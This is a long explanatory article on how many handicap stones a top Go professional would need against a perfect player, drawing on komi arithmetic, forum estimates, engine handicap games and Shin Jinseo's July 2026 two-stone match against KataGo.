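# How many handicap stones would a top Go professional need against God?

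## What the question asks and what professionals answered

Go is a two-player board game first recorded in 548 BC. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture an enemy stone or connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Go involves no luck or hidden information.

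An old question among serious Go players is how many handicap stones the best professional would need to have an even chance against God, meaning an opponent who never errs. The usual answers range from two to four. The number would measure how far the best players are from perfect play, and the question makes sense only because Go players have long used handicap stones to measure differences in strength.

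### Handicap stones and komi

That unit is the handicap stone. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places stones on the board before White's first move. By tradition, the first two stones go in opposite corners, and the third and fourth go in the remaining corners. The limit is normally nine. One amateur rank corresponds to one stone, so a 3-kyu player gives a 7-kyu player four stones and both expect a close game. Professional ranks are much closer together and can be less than a third of a stone apart.

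A game without handicap stones is an even game, but Black still has the advantage of moving first. To compensate, White receives points called komi, 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents ties. Organisers arrived at these figures by trial. In Japan, komi was once about 2.5 points, and they raised it in steps because Black kept winning too often. The last rise, from 5.5 to 6.5, came in 2002, after Black had won 51.855% of games at 5.5. In a handicap game, White normally receives only the half point.

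The fair komi is the one at which two flawless players would draw. Nobody can compute it for the full board, but under Chinese-style counting it should be odd, barring positions that leave some points neutral. This is because the board has 361 points, so if every point belongs to one side or the other at the end, the two totals differ by an odd number. Statistics from professional and computer games suggest that the fair komi is 7.

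### What a handicap is worth in points

If moving first is worth 7 points, a free move is worth about 14. Black is 7 points ahead on an empty board when it is Black's turn and 7 behind when it is White's, so making one side skip a turn shifts the result by 14.

If Black places a single stone and White moves next, the position is the start of a game without komi, and Black is 7 points ahead, which is half the value of a free move. Each further handicap stone is a full free move, because White doesn't get to answer it, so it adds another 14 points. With a fair komi of *k*, *n* stones are therefore worth (2*n* − 1) × *k* points.

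| Handicap | Free moves | Lead if fair komi is 7 | Lead if fair komi is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move, no komi | ½ | 7 | 5 |
| Two stones | 1½ | 21 | 15 |
| Three stones | 2½ | 35 | 25 |
| Four stones | 3½ | 49 | 35 |

Engines, the programs that play Go, estimate Black's lead with two stones at about 18.5 points, somewhat lower than the formula gives. A difference of that size is not very surprising, because the formula treats all free moves as equally valuable and the stones must go on the traditional points even if other points would be better.

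The last column is there for historical reasons. An introduction to the game from 1977 still put the first move at about 5 points. A player who believed that would have valued three stones at 25 points, not the modern 35. So an old answer of "three stones" may have meant a smaller gap to the person who gave it than it would today.

Points and stones are not fully interchangeable. One can also offset a difference in strength with reverse komi, which gives Black the first move and extra points. Black keeps those points however the game goes, but has to play well to benefit from a handicap stone. A participant in *How much stronger can AI be?*, a discussion on the Online Go Server forum, described handicap stones as a test of how well Black can attack, since a stone at the side of the board does little for a player who never uses it to harass White. But a contributor to *Statistical measures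 of ideal pro strength*, a discussion begun by BobMyers (2005), thought a stone was easier to use than extra komi, because many games end before anyone counts points.

The effect of a handicap also depends on the length of the game, because White wins it back through Black's small errors, and a longer game allows more of them. On a 9×9 board, where a game lasts 40 or 50 moves instead of 250 to 300, a single stone offsets a difference of about six ranks. The same 21 points would therefore offset different gaps in skill depending on the size of the board and the rate at which the players err.

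### Perfect play

Perfect play is play that secures the best result obtainable against every possible reply. That it exists in Go follows from the rules. The game is finite, without chance or hidden information, so one can in principle begin with all the finished positions, where the score is plain, and work backwards. In a position one move from the end, the player to move picks the continuation with the best score for him, and this gives the position a value. The same step then gives a value to the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the empty board. (The argument needs a rule against endless repetition, which most rule sets supply in some form.)

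Anybody can work out noughts and crosses completely, and the result is a draw. For Go, exact answers exist only for small boards. On 5×5, as a participant in *How much stronger can AI be?* pointed out, Black wins by 25 points, which is the entire board. A 9×9 board already allows about 10^38 legal positions. Chess has complete tables for endings with seven pieces or fewer, so players can look up what a flawless opponent would do. Go has no comparable tables, because the board fills up as the game goes on and hardly any two endings are alike.

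If the fair komi on the full board is 7, then with perfect play White wins by half a point at a komi of 7.5 and loses by half a point at 6.5. God would therefore start an even game in a theoretically lost position if he played Black at 7.5 or White at 6.5.

### Two kinds of God

So far, God has meant a perfect player, who chooses the move with the best guaranteed result regardless of the opponent. One can also imagine a God who knows what a particular professional tends to overlook and chooses the moves most likely to beat that professional, including moves that a flawless opponent would punish.

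The distinction hardly matters in an even game where God has the favourable colour, since either God wins every time. It matters much more when the professional gets two stones, because Black can then force a win by about 20 points. If only winning counts, all of White's moves are equally good because they all lose, and resigning at once is just as good. A usable opponent therefore needs another rule for choosing moves. The natural one is that God keeps the margin of defeat as small as possible, so he starts about 20 points behind and gains whatever Black loses through mistakes. A participant in *How much stronger can AI be?* proposed instead that God should lose as slowly as possible, which gives Black the most opportunities to make a mistake.

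Another contributor to the same discussion doubted that such a God would be good at giving handicaps. He argued that a perfect player giving five stones would see that it could not get a large territory against correct replies, and would settle for a small one. By the time the human made mistakes, the perfect player would have played too modestly to catch up. A program that played for the large territory from the start, and set traps drawn from a database of human games, might do far better. The contributor illustrated this with invented figures in which, against a top human with five stones, the perfect player wins 1% of games and the trap-setter wins half. A reply dismissed such a program as cheating and of no use for measuring strength.

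The worry is sound in principle but probably overstated. A God who concedes as little as possible still gains from every mistake, and a strong player can overcome an enormous handicap that way. After the Second World War, the Japanese professional Kitani Minoru gave nine stones to a strong amateur in a game with ten hours for each player. He won without trick plays and without killing any groups, even though he gave up a large group of his own. The game shows that White can win from a theoretically hopeless start without setting traps, but we can't use it to estimate how many stones a top professional would need, because amateurs make far more mistakes.

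Professionals seem to mean a perfect player when they invoke God at the board. Near the end of the deciding game of a world championship final in January 2016, the Chinese professional Ke Jie became convinced that he would lose by two and a half points even if a god came, according to *囲碁の「酷」と人智の「魔」* (夏 and 夏, 2016). He won by half a point because his opponent, the Korean Lee Sedol, played carelessly in the last stages and noticed a peculiarity of the Chinese rules too late. Ke's judgement may well have been right, in the sense that correct play by Lee would have beaten anyone.

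The professional therefore needs at least as many stones against a God who exploits weaknesses as against one who only plays perfectly. The difference also affects what games against engines can prove. In *Provocative Question*, a forum discussion from the years when programs still took handicaps from professionals, Althofer proposed that matches in which programs give stones to top humans would provide lower bounds for the number God could give. This must be right for a God who exploits weaknesses, because he could always copy the program. A God who merely keeps his theoretical loss small might win less often than a program that complicates the game. Most people who ask the question would not accept that as God, so from here on the God who exploits weaknesses is the safer reading wherever the two would need different handicaps.

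### The traditional answers

Go players often describe great skill as divine. Koreans call play beyond human reach "God's Go" (신의 바둑), and a single move of that quality is "the divine move", *kami no itte* in Japanese and 신의 한 수 in Korean. The phrase is also the title of a 2014 Korean film, which KMDb's *The Divine Move* describes as a revenge story about a professional Go player. Asia Business Daily's *The Realm of Ipshin* explains that the highest professional grade, 9-dan, is called *Ipshin*, "entering the divine". Players of that grade have still admitted that a god would have to give them handicap stones.

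The most common figure is three stones. The best-known statement in English comes from *EZ-GO*, a book by the American Go programmer and teacher Bruce Wilcox, in a passage that BobMyers reproduced. Wilcox wrote that most estimates place God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional reportedly would not bet his life on a game against God without four stones.

This is weak evidence, because Wilcox did not name the professional and was himself passing on a report. "Three ranks" is also imprecise. It means about three stones on the amateur scale, which is how everyone seems to have taken it, but it could mean less than one on the professional scale. The passage does show that people were already citing the figures three and four before any program could challenge a professional on even terms.

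These figures were still commonly accepted when Althofer put his questions to the forum. That month, the program Zen had beaten the Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki with handicaps of five stones and then four. One contributor repeated that a top professional would need "three or four stones to play God", but wondered whether this was too low, since chess engines were by then so far ahead of the best humans. But when asked whether a top human would ever lose to a program while taking four stones, another contributor answered no, and a third could not imagine handicaps going that high.

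In *How much stronger can AI be?*, a participant recalled that the Korean professional Shin Jinseo once placed himself three stones from perfection and said he would bet everything he had on a four-stone game against God. The participant was writing from memory and gave no source. Someone answered that Shin would not say so today. Since the reported remark, Shin has played KataGo, a leading engine, with two stones. In July 2026 he lost the first game and won the next two, as 천 (2026) reported in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*.

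Another reason for caution about the Shin quotation is its similarity to the remark in Wilcox's book, which also gives three stones as the estimate and four as the handicap for an extreme bet. Shin was born in 2000, and BobMyers was discussing the Wilcox passage in 2005, so Shin cannot be the professional Wilcox meant. Shin may have repeated a familiar saying, or a forum user may have attributed it to the strongest player of the day, but the available evidence doesn't show which.

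Similar figures attributed to Cho Chikun, Kobayashi Koichi, Otake Hideo, Fujisawa Shuko, Lee Changho and Lee Sedol have no traced source. Any of these players may have given one in an interview or casual conversation, but unless the occasion and wording are known, attaching a player's name to a figure does not make it more credible.

### What the stake changes

Three stones and four stones may be answers to different questions, since the person who says "four" is usually talking about a game with his life or fortune at stake.

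In a friendly game, a fair handicap gives each side an even chance of winning. In a bet, the chance a sensible player demands depends on the stakes. If winning brings a gain *G* and losing brings a loss *L*, the bet is worth taking only if the probability of winning exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). This threshold is one half when gain and loss are equal, and 99% when losing is 99 times as bad as winning is good. For most people, death is worse than that. A professional whose life is at stake therefore wants a margin of safety on top of the fair handicap, even though both players are as strong as in a friendly game.

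The number of stones needed for such a margin depends on how much one stone improves the odds, and the contributors to BobMyers's discussion disagreed about that. According to BobMyers, the American Go Association's rating system assumes that a player who is one stone stronger wins 83% of even games, and a player who is two stones stronger wins 97%. Alex Weldon, an amateur 3-dan, thought this was far too high and cited amateur results of around 65% for one stone. Another contributor put the figures at 67% for one stone and 83% for two.

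Extending these rates to more stones gives very different margins. At 83% the odds are about five to one, and if each stone multiplies them by five, three stones beyond the fair handicap raise the chance of winning to 99%. At 67% each stone only doubles the odds, and reaching 99% takes nearly seven. A professional who thought three stones fair and wanted to be 99% sure of surviving would then ask for six stones at the first rate and about ten at the second, both well above four.

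So either the professional in the story was willing to take a bigger risk than he suggested, or a single stone matters much more at the top than it does among amateurs. The second is quite plausible. One contributor noted that weaker players' results vary more, and variation lets the worse-placed side win. God's play does not vary in quality at all, and a top professional's varies less than an amateur's, so the 14 points from one more stone might take him most of the way from an even chance to near certainty. The fair handicap may also have been less than three stones, with four already including a generous allowance for fear. Wilcox's wording allows for this, because the professional said only that he would not stake his life on fewer than four stones.

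## Estimates from calculation and from games against engines

Before programs could challenge professionals on even terms, amateurs tried to calculate God's handicap from facts about human games. Two attempts gave four and four and a half stones, close to the traditional answers, but both depend on figures that the amateurs had more or less chosen themselves.

### Two calculations without engines

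In December 2005, BobMyers estimated that God is 4.5 stones stronger than a professional. After a professional game, commentators often point out a move that would have won it for the loser, and he assumed that they find one in half of all games. A professional wins half his games against an equal, and these moves would turn half of his losses into wins, so somebody who played as well as the commentators analyse would win 75%. If a 67% win rate means a difference of one stone and 83% means two, 75% means about 1.5. BobMyers then assumed that God's lead over professionals is three times as large.

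Dave Sigaty, who had watched a year and a half of professional commentary on Japanese television, disputed the first step. He replied that commentators do find improvements for the loser, but not clear wins in half of the games. The winner could also have played better before that point, and the loser before that, and so on back to the first move, which leads back to the original question. He seems to be right, because you can't know that a better move would have won without knowing how far behind the loser was, and in 2005 nobody could measure that reliably.

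The factor of three is a bigger problem, because nothing supports it. BobMyers called it "relatively uncontroversial", but he had used a factor of four in his example a day earlier. Even with a factor of three, the result depends on how often a one-stone advantage wins. If it wins 83% of games, a 75% winning rate corresponds to a lead of only about 0.7 stones, and the estimate of God's lead falls from 4.5 stones to two.

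The second calculation comes from the computer-go mailing list, where a contributor who signed as Brian tried to infer how often professionals err from how often Black wins. Between flawless players, Black would probably win every game at a komi of 6.5. In title matches between top professionals he wins about 53%, and errors must account for the difference. If both players lost two points on 1% of their turns, each would have a 27% chance of making no errors in 130 turns. Black, who wins whenever he makes no more errors than White, would win about 63% of games. That is more than 53%, so professionals must err more often. Brian settled on 9%, or about a dozen errors per player per game. A dozen two-point errors add up to 24 points, so at six points a stone God would be four stones ahead.

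The last step is off by a factor of about two, because six points is roughly the value of the first move, or half a stone. In Vargo's *KataGo* (2020), a forum discussion about the engine of that name, Bill Spight recalled that his 1976 statistics on handicap games between professionals had given about 13¾ points a stone. At 12 to 14 points a stone, Brian's 24 points come to about two stones.

The estimate of a dozen errors per player is no more reliable. In the model, an error rate of 9% gives Black a winning rate of 54%, while a rate of about 22%, or 28 errors per player, gives him 53%. Those 28 errors would lose 56 points, which is four stones even if each stone is worth 14 points. Lowering Black's winning rate by one percentage point therefore more than doubles the estimate. Real errors also differ in size, and an occasional ten-point blunder would make the results vary as much as dozens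 of small errors would, while losing far fewer points in total. Black's winning rate therefore can't determine the handicap, and a better measurement needs an opponent stronger than the professionals.

### AlphaGo and the stones between programs

The first such opponent was AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind. It combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate the probability of winning from a position. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee won the fourth game. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, he played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals around New Year 2017 and then beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player,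 3–0 in May. That October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games. It won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee and 89–11 against Master.

These were all even games, so they show which side is stronger but give little indication of how much stronger, because a program that always wins by half a point has the same record as one that always wins by thirty.

David Silver, the project's lead researcher at DeepMind, gave some figures in stones in a talk during the Ke Jie match, as Okun reported from Wuzhen. The version that beat Fan Hui could give four stones to Zen and Crazy Stone, the best programs before it. The version that beat Lee could give three stones to the Fan Hui version, and Master was another three stones stronger. If these differences can be added up, Master should have been able to give Lee more than three stones, because the version that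 beat him was already stronger than he was.

Silver warned that these stones do not necessarily convert into human handicaps. Professionals at the event suggested that this is because AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead. It picks moves by the probability of winning, not the margin, so a version that starts with three extra stones gives points away as long as its estimate stays high, and the stronger version can catch up. The professionals gave the same explanation for Ke Jie's loss by only half a point the day before. A human with three stones would try to protect the lead, and so might need fewer stones than a program that is equally strong in even games.

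The figures also come from games with different komi. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi pointed out that White still received 7.5 points of komi in the earlier four-stone tests, which makes those four stones worth less than usual, while the new figures were for games without komi. He also read the versions' ratings off Silver's graph and got roughly 370 rating points for each of the last three stones. On that scale, a player with a 370-point lead wins 89% of games. This is higher than the 83% that already seemed too high to some amateurs, and it fits the suspicion that a stone decides more games when the players make fewer errors.

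### Professionals who took stones

Games in which humans take the stones need no conversion. A small handicap is clearly not enough. Hane's *Golaxy vs Top Players 30 Handicap Games* reports that the engine Golaxy played White without komi, which gives Black a lead of about 7 points, and won all 30 games against top professionals and one amateur. Xie Ke, a 5-dan professional, then beat it in a further game.

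The most extensive evidence on two-stone handicaps comes from FineArt, an engine made by the Chinese company Tencent. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*, FineArt played 34 games against professionals in the days after an upgrade on 10 January 2018, giving two stones in each, and won 30. It beat Ke Jie in 77 moves on 17 January, and he admitted that it was as strong as he was even after giving two stones.

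The professionals won 4 of the 34 games, or 12%, and other reports give similar rates. In Lantz's *go lives*, an interview from August 2026, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that FineArt wins about 90% of games when it gives professionals two stones, slightly less against the very best and usually more against average professionals. A participant in *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*, a forum discussion from 2021, wrote that the Japanese professional Onishi Ryuhei had played about 200 two-stone games against FineArt and won around 10%. Nobody else seems to have recorded Onishi's total, so it may be quite inaccurate, but his win rate is similar to the others.

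If a professional wins 10% of games with two stones, he would need three to three and a half for an even chance. The odds against him with two stones are nine to one. Each further stone improves his odds about fivefold at 83% a stone, or about eightfold at 89%, so he needs between one and one and a half more. At the amateur rate of 67% he would need more than five in total, but this rate is hard to believe for professionals. WindCaliber, who took part in Hane's discussion, guessed without calculating that top humans would have a good chance of playing evenly with three stones if White kept the normal komi.

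These games were fast and informal, though. Onishi had about a minute per move, and participants in *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable* (2017) took for granted that fast games favour programs. Humans have done better with more time and something at stake. In November 2018 the Chinese professional Li Qincheng won a tournament run by Tencent and then beat FineArt with two stones in an exhibition game with two hours per player. According to Uberdude (2018) in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, Li steered the game into an early fight with a clear goal that a human could read out, which left FineArt little chance to catch up through better judgement of the whole board. Another participant, John Fairbairn, believed that Black had also given White 7.5 points of komi. If so, Li's handicap was worth only about 11 points instead of the usual 18.5.

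The komi matters for Lee Sedol's last match too. In December 2019 he played three games against HanDol, an engine by the South Korean company NHN. He won the first with two stones, lost the second without a handicap and lost the third with two stones, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020). White received 7.5 points of komi in the first game, according to Yeo (2019), and in the third, according to *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019). Lee therefore won one game and lost one with a lead of about 11 points, although people often cite this as a result at two stones.

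This looks much better for the human than the FineArt results, but HanDol was a poor opponent for testing this. Yeo reported that it had trained on handicap games for only two months. It lost the first game because it overlooked a simple way for Lee to capture three important stones, a move that Lee said any professional would have found. After the third game he still doubted that HanDol was strong at handicap Go, and suggested that one of his younger colleagues would probably have beaten it. Lee was not in good form either, since he had played no official games for five months. In ten days of practice with two stones, he had won fewer than half of his games.

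Engines from those years gave handicaps badly because an engine that looks only at the probability of winning gets little guidance when that probability is close to zero. Uberdude noted that Elf, a strong network of the time, estimated White's chances at 0.4% at the start of a two-stone game, even with 7.5 points of komi. If every move leaves White at about 0.4%, the engine can hardly distinguish good moves from bad ones. It becomes strong again only once Black has made enough mistakes.

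### KataGo and a stand-in for a professional

KataGo, an open-source engine created by the programmer David Wu, largely avoids this difficulty. It learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, but unlike the earlier engines it also estimates the score. It can therefore distinguish being 15 points behind from being 18 behind, even if it would lose both games against good play. According to Morse, Wu also trained it on games between a copy with many playouts and a copy with few. The copy with more playouts learned to choose aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer, and KataGo can use this style when it gives a handicap.

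In March 2020 the forum user Vargo tried to find out how many stones KataGo could give a professional, using an engine in place of the professional. He started with network number 125 of Leela Zero, another open-source engine, which played at roughly professional level with 8,000 simulated lines per move. KataGo could give this network many stones, but Vargo suspected the test was unfair because Leela Zero played too passively when far ahead. So he weakened KataGo until it matched Leela Zero in even games. The weakened KataGo won about 32% of them with 16 simulated lines per move, 48% with 35, and 75% with 50. He then used the 35-line version as the professional and had it take stones from KataGo at full strength.

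| KataGo as White | Stones given | Score for White, original software | Score for White, revised software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 simulated lines | 3 | 24–11 | 7–28 |
| 8,000 simulated lines | 5 | 6–4 | 0–10 |
| 8,000 simulated lines | 3 | not played | 4–6 |

At first the stronger side won even when it gave five stones. Wu, who posts as lightvector, replied that this estimate was probably too high. KataGo played aggressively when it gave stones, but when it received them it did not yet play as carefully as a professional trying to win would. He had just written a change to fix this. Vargo repeated the games the next day with the new software playing Black, and the results reversed. The fair handicap fell from about five stones to just under three.

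With the same network and number of playouts, a change of style alone was worth at least two stones, so the value of a handicap depends heavily on how Black uses it. Wu thought even the revised test might overstate the handicap KataGo could give a human. The stand-in may also make different mistakes from a professional. Morse thinks top humans calculate variations about as well as engines and fall behind mainly in judging which of several outcomes is better, whereas an engine limited to 35 playouts calculates very little. Still, just under three stones is more credible than five, and it is close to the estimate from the FineArt games.

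### When the gap is a lower bound

If a professional needs three stones for an even chance against an engine, he needs at least three against God, who could play the engine's moves.

The lower bound holds even if the engine plays badly. Lee beat HanDol because it blundered, so the resulting bound is lower than a better engine would have given, but it is still valid. Because engines can make such mistakes, a human win with two stones does not show whether two stones would be enough against God.

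The bound applies only to the player who takes the stones, so Vargo's result is a lower bound for KataGo at 35 playouts, and AlphaGo's three stones are a lower bound for an older AlphaGo. It also applies only at the same time limit. The FineArt games suggest that professionals need at least three stones against God at a minute per move, but they might need fewer with several hours to think. In slow games, the results up to 2019 hardly establish a bound of two stones, because Black seems to have given komi in both events and won at least once in each. This is one reason the July 2026 match between Shin Jinseo and KataGo was worth playing.

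### How far the engines are from God

Turning the lower bound into an estimate would require adding the handicap the engine itself would need against God. After FineArt's two-stone wins, the International Go Federation wrote that Go programs were perhaps "getting close to Go God". Engines have kept improving since then, so the programs of that time were certainly not perfect.

KataGo's developers finished their main private training run in June 2020, and volunteers have continued the training in public since then, according to the project's website. In April 2026 the project adopted a large new network contributed by an outside group. On 29 July 2026 it released the first official version to support transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Its announcement described the new networks as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models", so the earlier networks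 must have been making errors that cost them games.

Results on small boards also suggest that KataGo falls short of perfect play. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* presents a network trained for several months on 9×9 games alone, using three personal graphics cards. It is much stronger on that board than the networks from the main run, so those networks were well short of perfect play on a board with less than a quarter of the full board's points. They were trained mainly on the full board, so their 9×9 errors don't carry over directly, but it would be surprising if they had mastered the much harder game.

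These results are hard to convert into handicap stones. When players rarely make mistakes, a single point can decide the game, so a new network might beat the old one nine times out of ten while being only a few points better. Win rates between engines would then overstate the remaining gap to God. But they can also understate it, because two engines that share a misjudgement don't punish each other for it, and their games don't show that God would.

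If KataGo were already close to perfect at 1,600 playouts (simulated lines of play), searching five times as many should barely help. In Vargo's revised tests, the stand-in with three stones won 80% of its games against KataGo at 1,600 playouts and 60% at 8,000. If each stone multiplies the odds of winning by five, the extra search was worth a little over half a stone. This would suggest that the 2020 engine was at least half a stone from God at the lower setting, but the 60% figure comes from only ten games, too few to distinguish it reliably from 80%.

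## Shin Jinseo against KataGo with two stones, July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. They were the first slow, serious test of that handicap. He lost the first game on 17 July and won the other two on 19 and 21 July. The event's Korean name, 기신전 (棋神戰), means "Go god match".

The newspaper Korea Economic Daily and the publisher of a popular series of school mathematics books sponsored the match. They wanted to bring a human and an engine together again ten years after Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo, as 정 (2026) explained in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*. Shin received 250 million won, including his playing fees, and a Genesis G90 car for winning the series, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

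### The terms

Shin placed two stones and gave White half a point of komi, which put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start by KataGo's estimate. Li Qincheng and Lee Sedol had apparently given White 7.5 points in their slow two-stone games, so they started with smaller leads.

Shin had five hours for each game, plus overtime at 30 seconds a move. IT之家 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) that KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. KataGo also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, the Yangcheng Evening News reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The second game lasted about 4 hours and 50 minutes, and KataGo can have used at most about 50 minutes of that. Shin thought for about four hours, roughly five times as long as KataGo.

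### The three games

On move 3 of the first game, KataGo approached one of Shin's corner stones from an unusual distance. Nate Morse told Lantz that Shin took this to mean KataGo would try to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. Shin responded too defensively, and when KataGo then forced him to be more active, he overdid it and started a fight in the centre. Engine estimates of his winning chances began at 99%, started to fall after move 70 and were below 50% by move 102. He resigned after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

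The 99% is an engine's estimated chance of winning with Black's lead against an opponent of its own strength. It is a poor guide to a human's chances, since professionals with the same lead had won only about 10% of their games against FineArt.

Shin had spent more than a month preparing a plan for the second game. He led KataGo into the "flying knife", one of the longest joseki, which are worked-out corner sequences similar to openings in chess. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board. Shin had memorised the right answers from studying with KataGo, so he could get through a very complicated fight without working it out during the game. The sequence also left less empty space in which KataGo could catch up. Morse pointed out that KataGo has no information about whether its opponent is a human who has memorised joseki, so it could not allow for this.

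Shin was still comfortably ahead after 150 moves. Then he attacked a large white group in the centre and cut it at move 160. This raised his lead from 6 points to 8 but lowered his estimated winning chances for the first time, from 99% to 98%, because it made the position more complicated. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate fell as low as 89% before Shin found the right sequence. He won by 4.5 points. Afterwards he said his opening plan had worked, but at one point in the middle of the game he had thought he was losing. He had hoped to win all three games, but after the first he thought winning even one would be difficult.

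IT之家, 이데일리's *'신공지능' 신진서, AI 벽 드디어 넘었다...2점 깔고 카타고에 첫 승* (2026) and 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, all give the length of this game as 290 moves, while the Yangcheng Evening News gives 299. The first three may well rely on a single news agency report, but the score also supports 290 over 299. Korean rules count surrounded points and captured stones. Because the board has an odd number of points, Black's margin before komi in a two-stone game is odd when the number of moves is even, and vice versa, provided no neutral points are left over. Shin's margin before komi was 5, so the number of moves should be even. The third game, with 221 moves and a margin of 12, also fits this rule.

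In that game KataGo changed its opening, and Shin avoided fighting almost entirely. At move 80 he launched an attack that gave him a large framework from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory. He won by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reported in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*. After the series he said that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that building the game in his own style was far more important. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes these remarks from the Korea Economic Daily.

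### What Shin gave back

Shin started with a lead of 18.5 points. His errors reduced that lead and KataGo's errors increased it, so subtracting his final lead from 18.5 gives his net loss, which is the points he lost through errors minus the points KataGo lost.

| Game | Moves | Result | Shin's net loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | more than 18.5 |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
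| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

Shin lost an average of only 0.06 points a move over his about 110 moves in the third game. Morse said he could not call any of them a mistake. Shin's lead shrank through tiny concessions, many of which he made on purpose to keep the position simple. In the first game, he lost his entire 18.5-point lead within about 50 of his own moves.

The second game can be used to estimate roughly how many points the flying knife saved Shin. He had lost about 12.5 points by the time he cut at move 160. If he lost none during his 26 memorised moves, he lost them all over his next 53 moves, at almost a quarter of a point per move. At that rate, playing those 26 moves without preparation would have lost him about 6 more points, more than his winning margin.

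Shin's net loss of 7 points in the third game understates his distance from perfect play if KataGo also made errors. If KataGo lost 3 points, for example, Shin lost 10, and God would not have given him the 3 back. The jump in Shin's lead from 6 to 8 points at move 160 is a small sign that KataGo's judgement was imperfect. A correct estimate already assumes that Black will find his best move, so it can't rise when he plays it. Either KataGo had just made an error or one of the two estimates was wrong. One can measure an engine's errors exactly only in positions that a solver has solved, such as the endgame puzzles used to test KataGo in *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024).

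The starting lead is also an estimate. According to a reader's comment under Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*, KataGo's score lead is the change in komi that KataGo estimates would make the game even, and it becomes less reliable when one side is far ahead. If two stones are worth the 21 points that the simple formula gives, Shin's net losses were 16.5 and 9.5 points.

Shin might also lose more points with a smaller handicap. Moving first without komi puts Black about 7 points ahead, so a net loss of 7 seems to imply that Shin could give KataGo a close game on those terms. Morse drew this implication himself, but called it absurd and said he did not think it was true. Shin kept the game simple by giving up points he could spare. With a 7-point lead he would have had few to spare, and he would have had to accept more fights like those that lost him the first game.

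### Whether KataGo was in handicap mode

An engine normally chooses its moves as if its opponent were equally strong. That works badly for White in a handicap game, because White can win only if Black makes mistakes. KataGo's handicap mode instead uses the aggressive style it learned in training games against copies of itself with fewer playouts. In those games, one side had up to eight times as many playouts as the other, and the network received this information along with the position. The side with fewer playouts learned to prefer simple positions.

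Wu explained in *KataGo new run* that the weaker side never plays badly on purpose. In an actual game, handicap mode does not reduce anyone's playouts. The network receives an input indicating that it is the stronger side, and its choice of moves changes accordingly. But the training opponents were not humans, and a copy of KataGo with few playouts would probably make mistakes in the flying knife, so handicap mode might still have led KataGo into Shin's preparation.

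KataGo's handicap mode was probably off in Seoul. Morse told Lantz that some features that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games "were tuned down a little bit" for this first match. He thought that with handicap mode on, KataGo would have made the fight in the second game harder and could have won the game. Shin said that AI is "too perfect" and does not play low-probability gambits even when it is behind. That is how one would expect KataGo to play with the mode off, so Shin may have been describing a setting more than a weakness of AI in general.

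The main evidence against this is move 3 of the first game. Morse at first took it as a sign that handicap mode was on, because a stronger player often opens with an odd move to take the opponent out of familiar positions. KataGo's search is slightly random, so it could have played the move with the mode off, but Morse considered this "astoundingly unlikely". The mode may have been on for the first game only, but nothing else suggests that anyone changed the settings during the series.

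If it was off throughout, Shin faced something closer to a God who only plays perfectly than to one who exploits weaknesses.

### Did the terms favour Shin?

PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the two-stone handicap, and Shin himself says that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible. The match conditions also helped him in other ways. He had far more time, KataGo could not calculate during his turns, and it ran on a single set of consumer graphics cards. He could also practise against the same freely available program for as long as he liked beforehand.

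KataGo's shorter time limit alone may have decided the second game. Vargo's 2020 tests suggested that five times as many playouts were worth a little over half a stone, or about 7 points. If that still holds, giving KataGo as much time as Shin could have turned his 4.5-point win into a loss, though probably not his 11.5-point win. This estimate is rough because the tests were small and the older network may have gained more from extra search.

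Researchers had earlier trained an AI that could beat KataGo by exploiting its misjudgement of nested groups of stones, and humans could copy its method. Morse said that further training had largely fixed the flaw and that the flaw played no part in Shin's wins.

The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which 观察者网 cited, considered Shin's two wins in a row highly significant because KataGo had won its earlier two-stone games against professionals overwhelmingly. Most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose the series and would have counted a single win as a success. According to Morse, professionals who beat FineArt with two stones usually win by 0.5 or 1.5 points, and he did not think anyone had ever won by 11.5.

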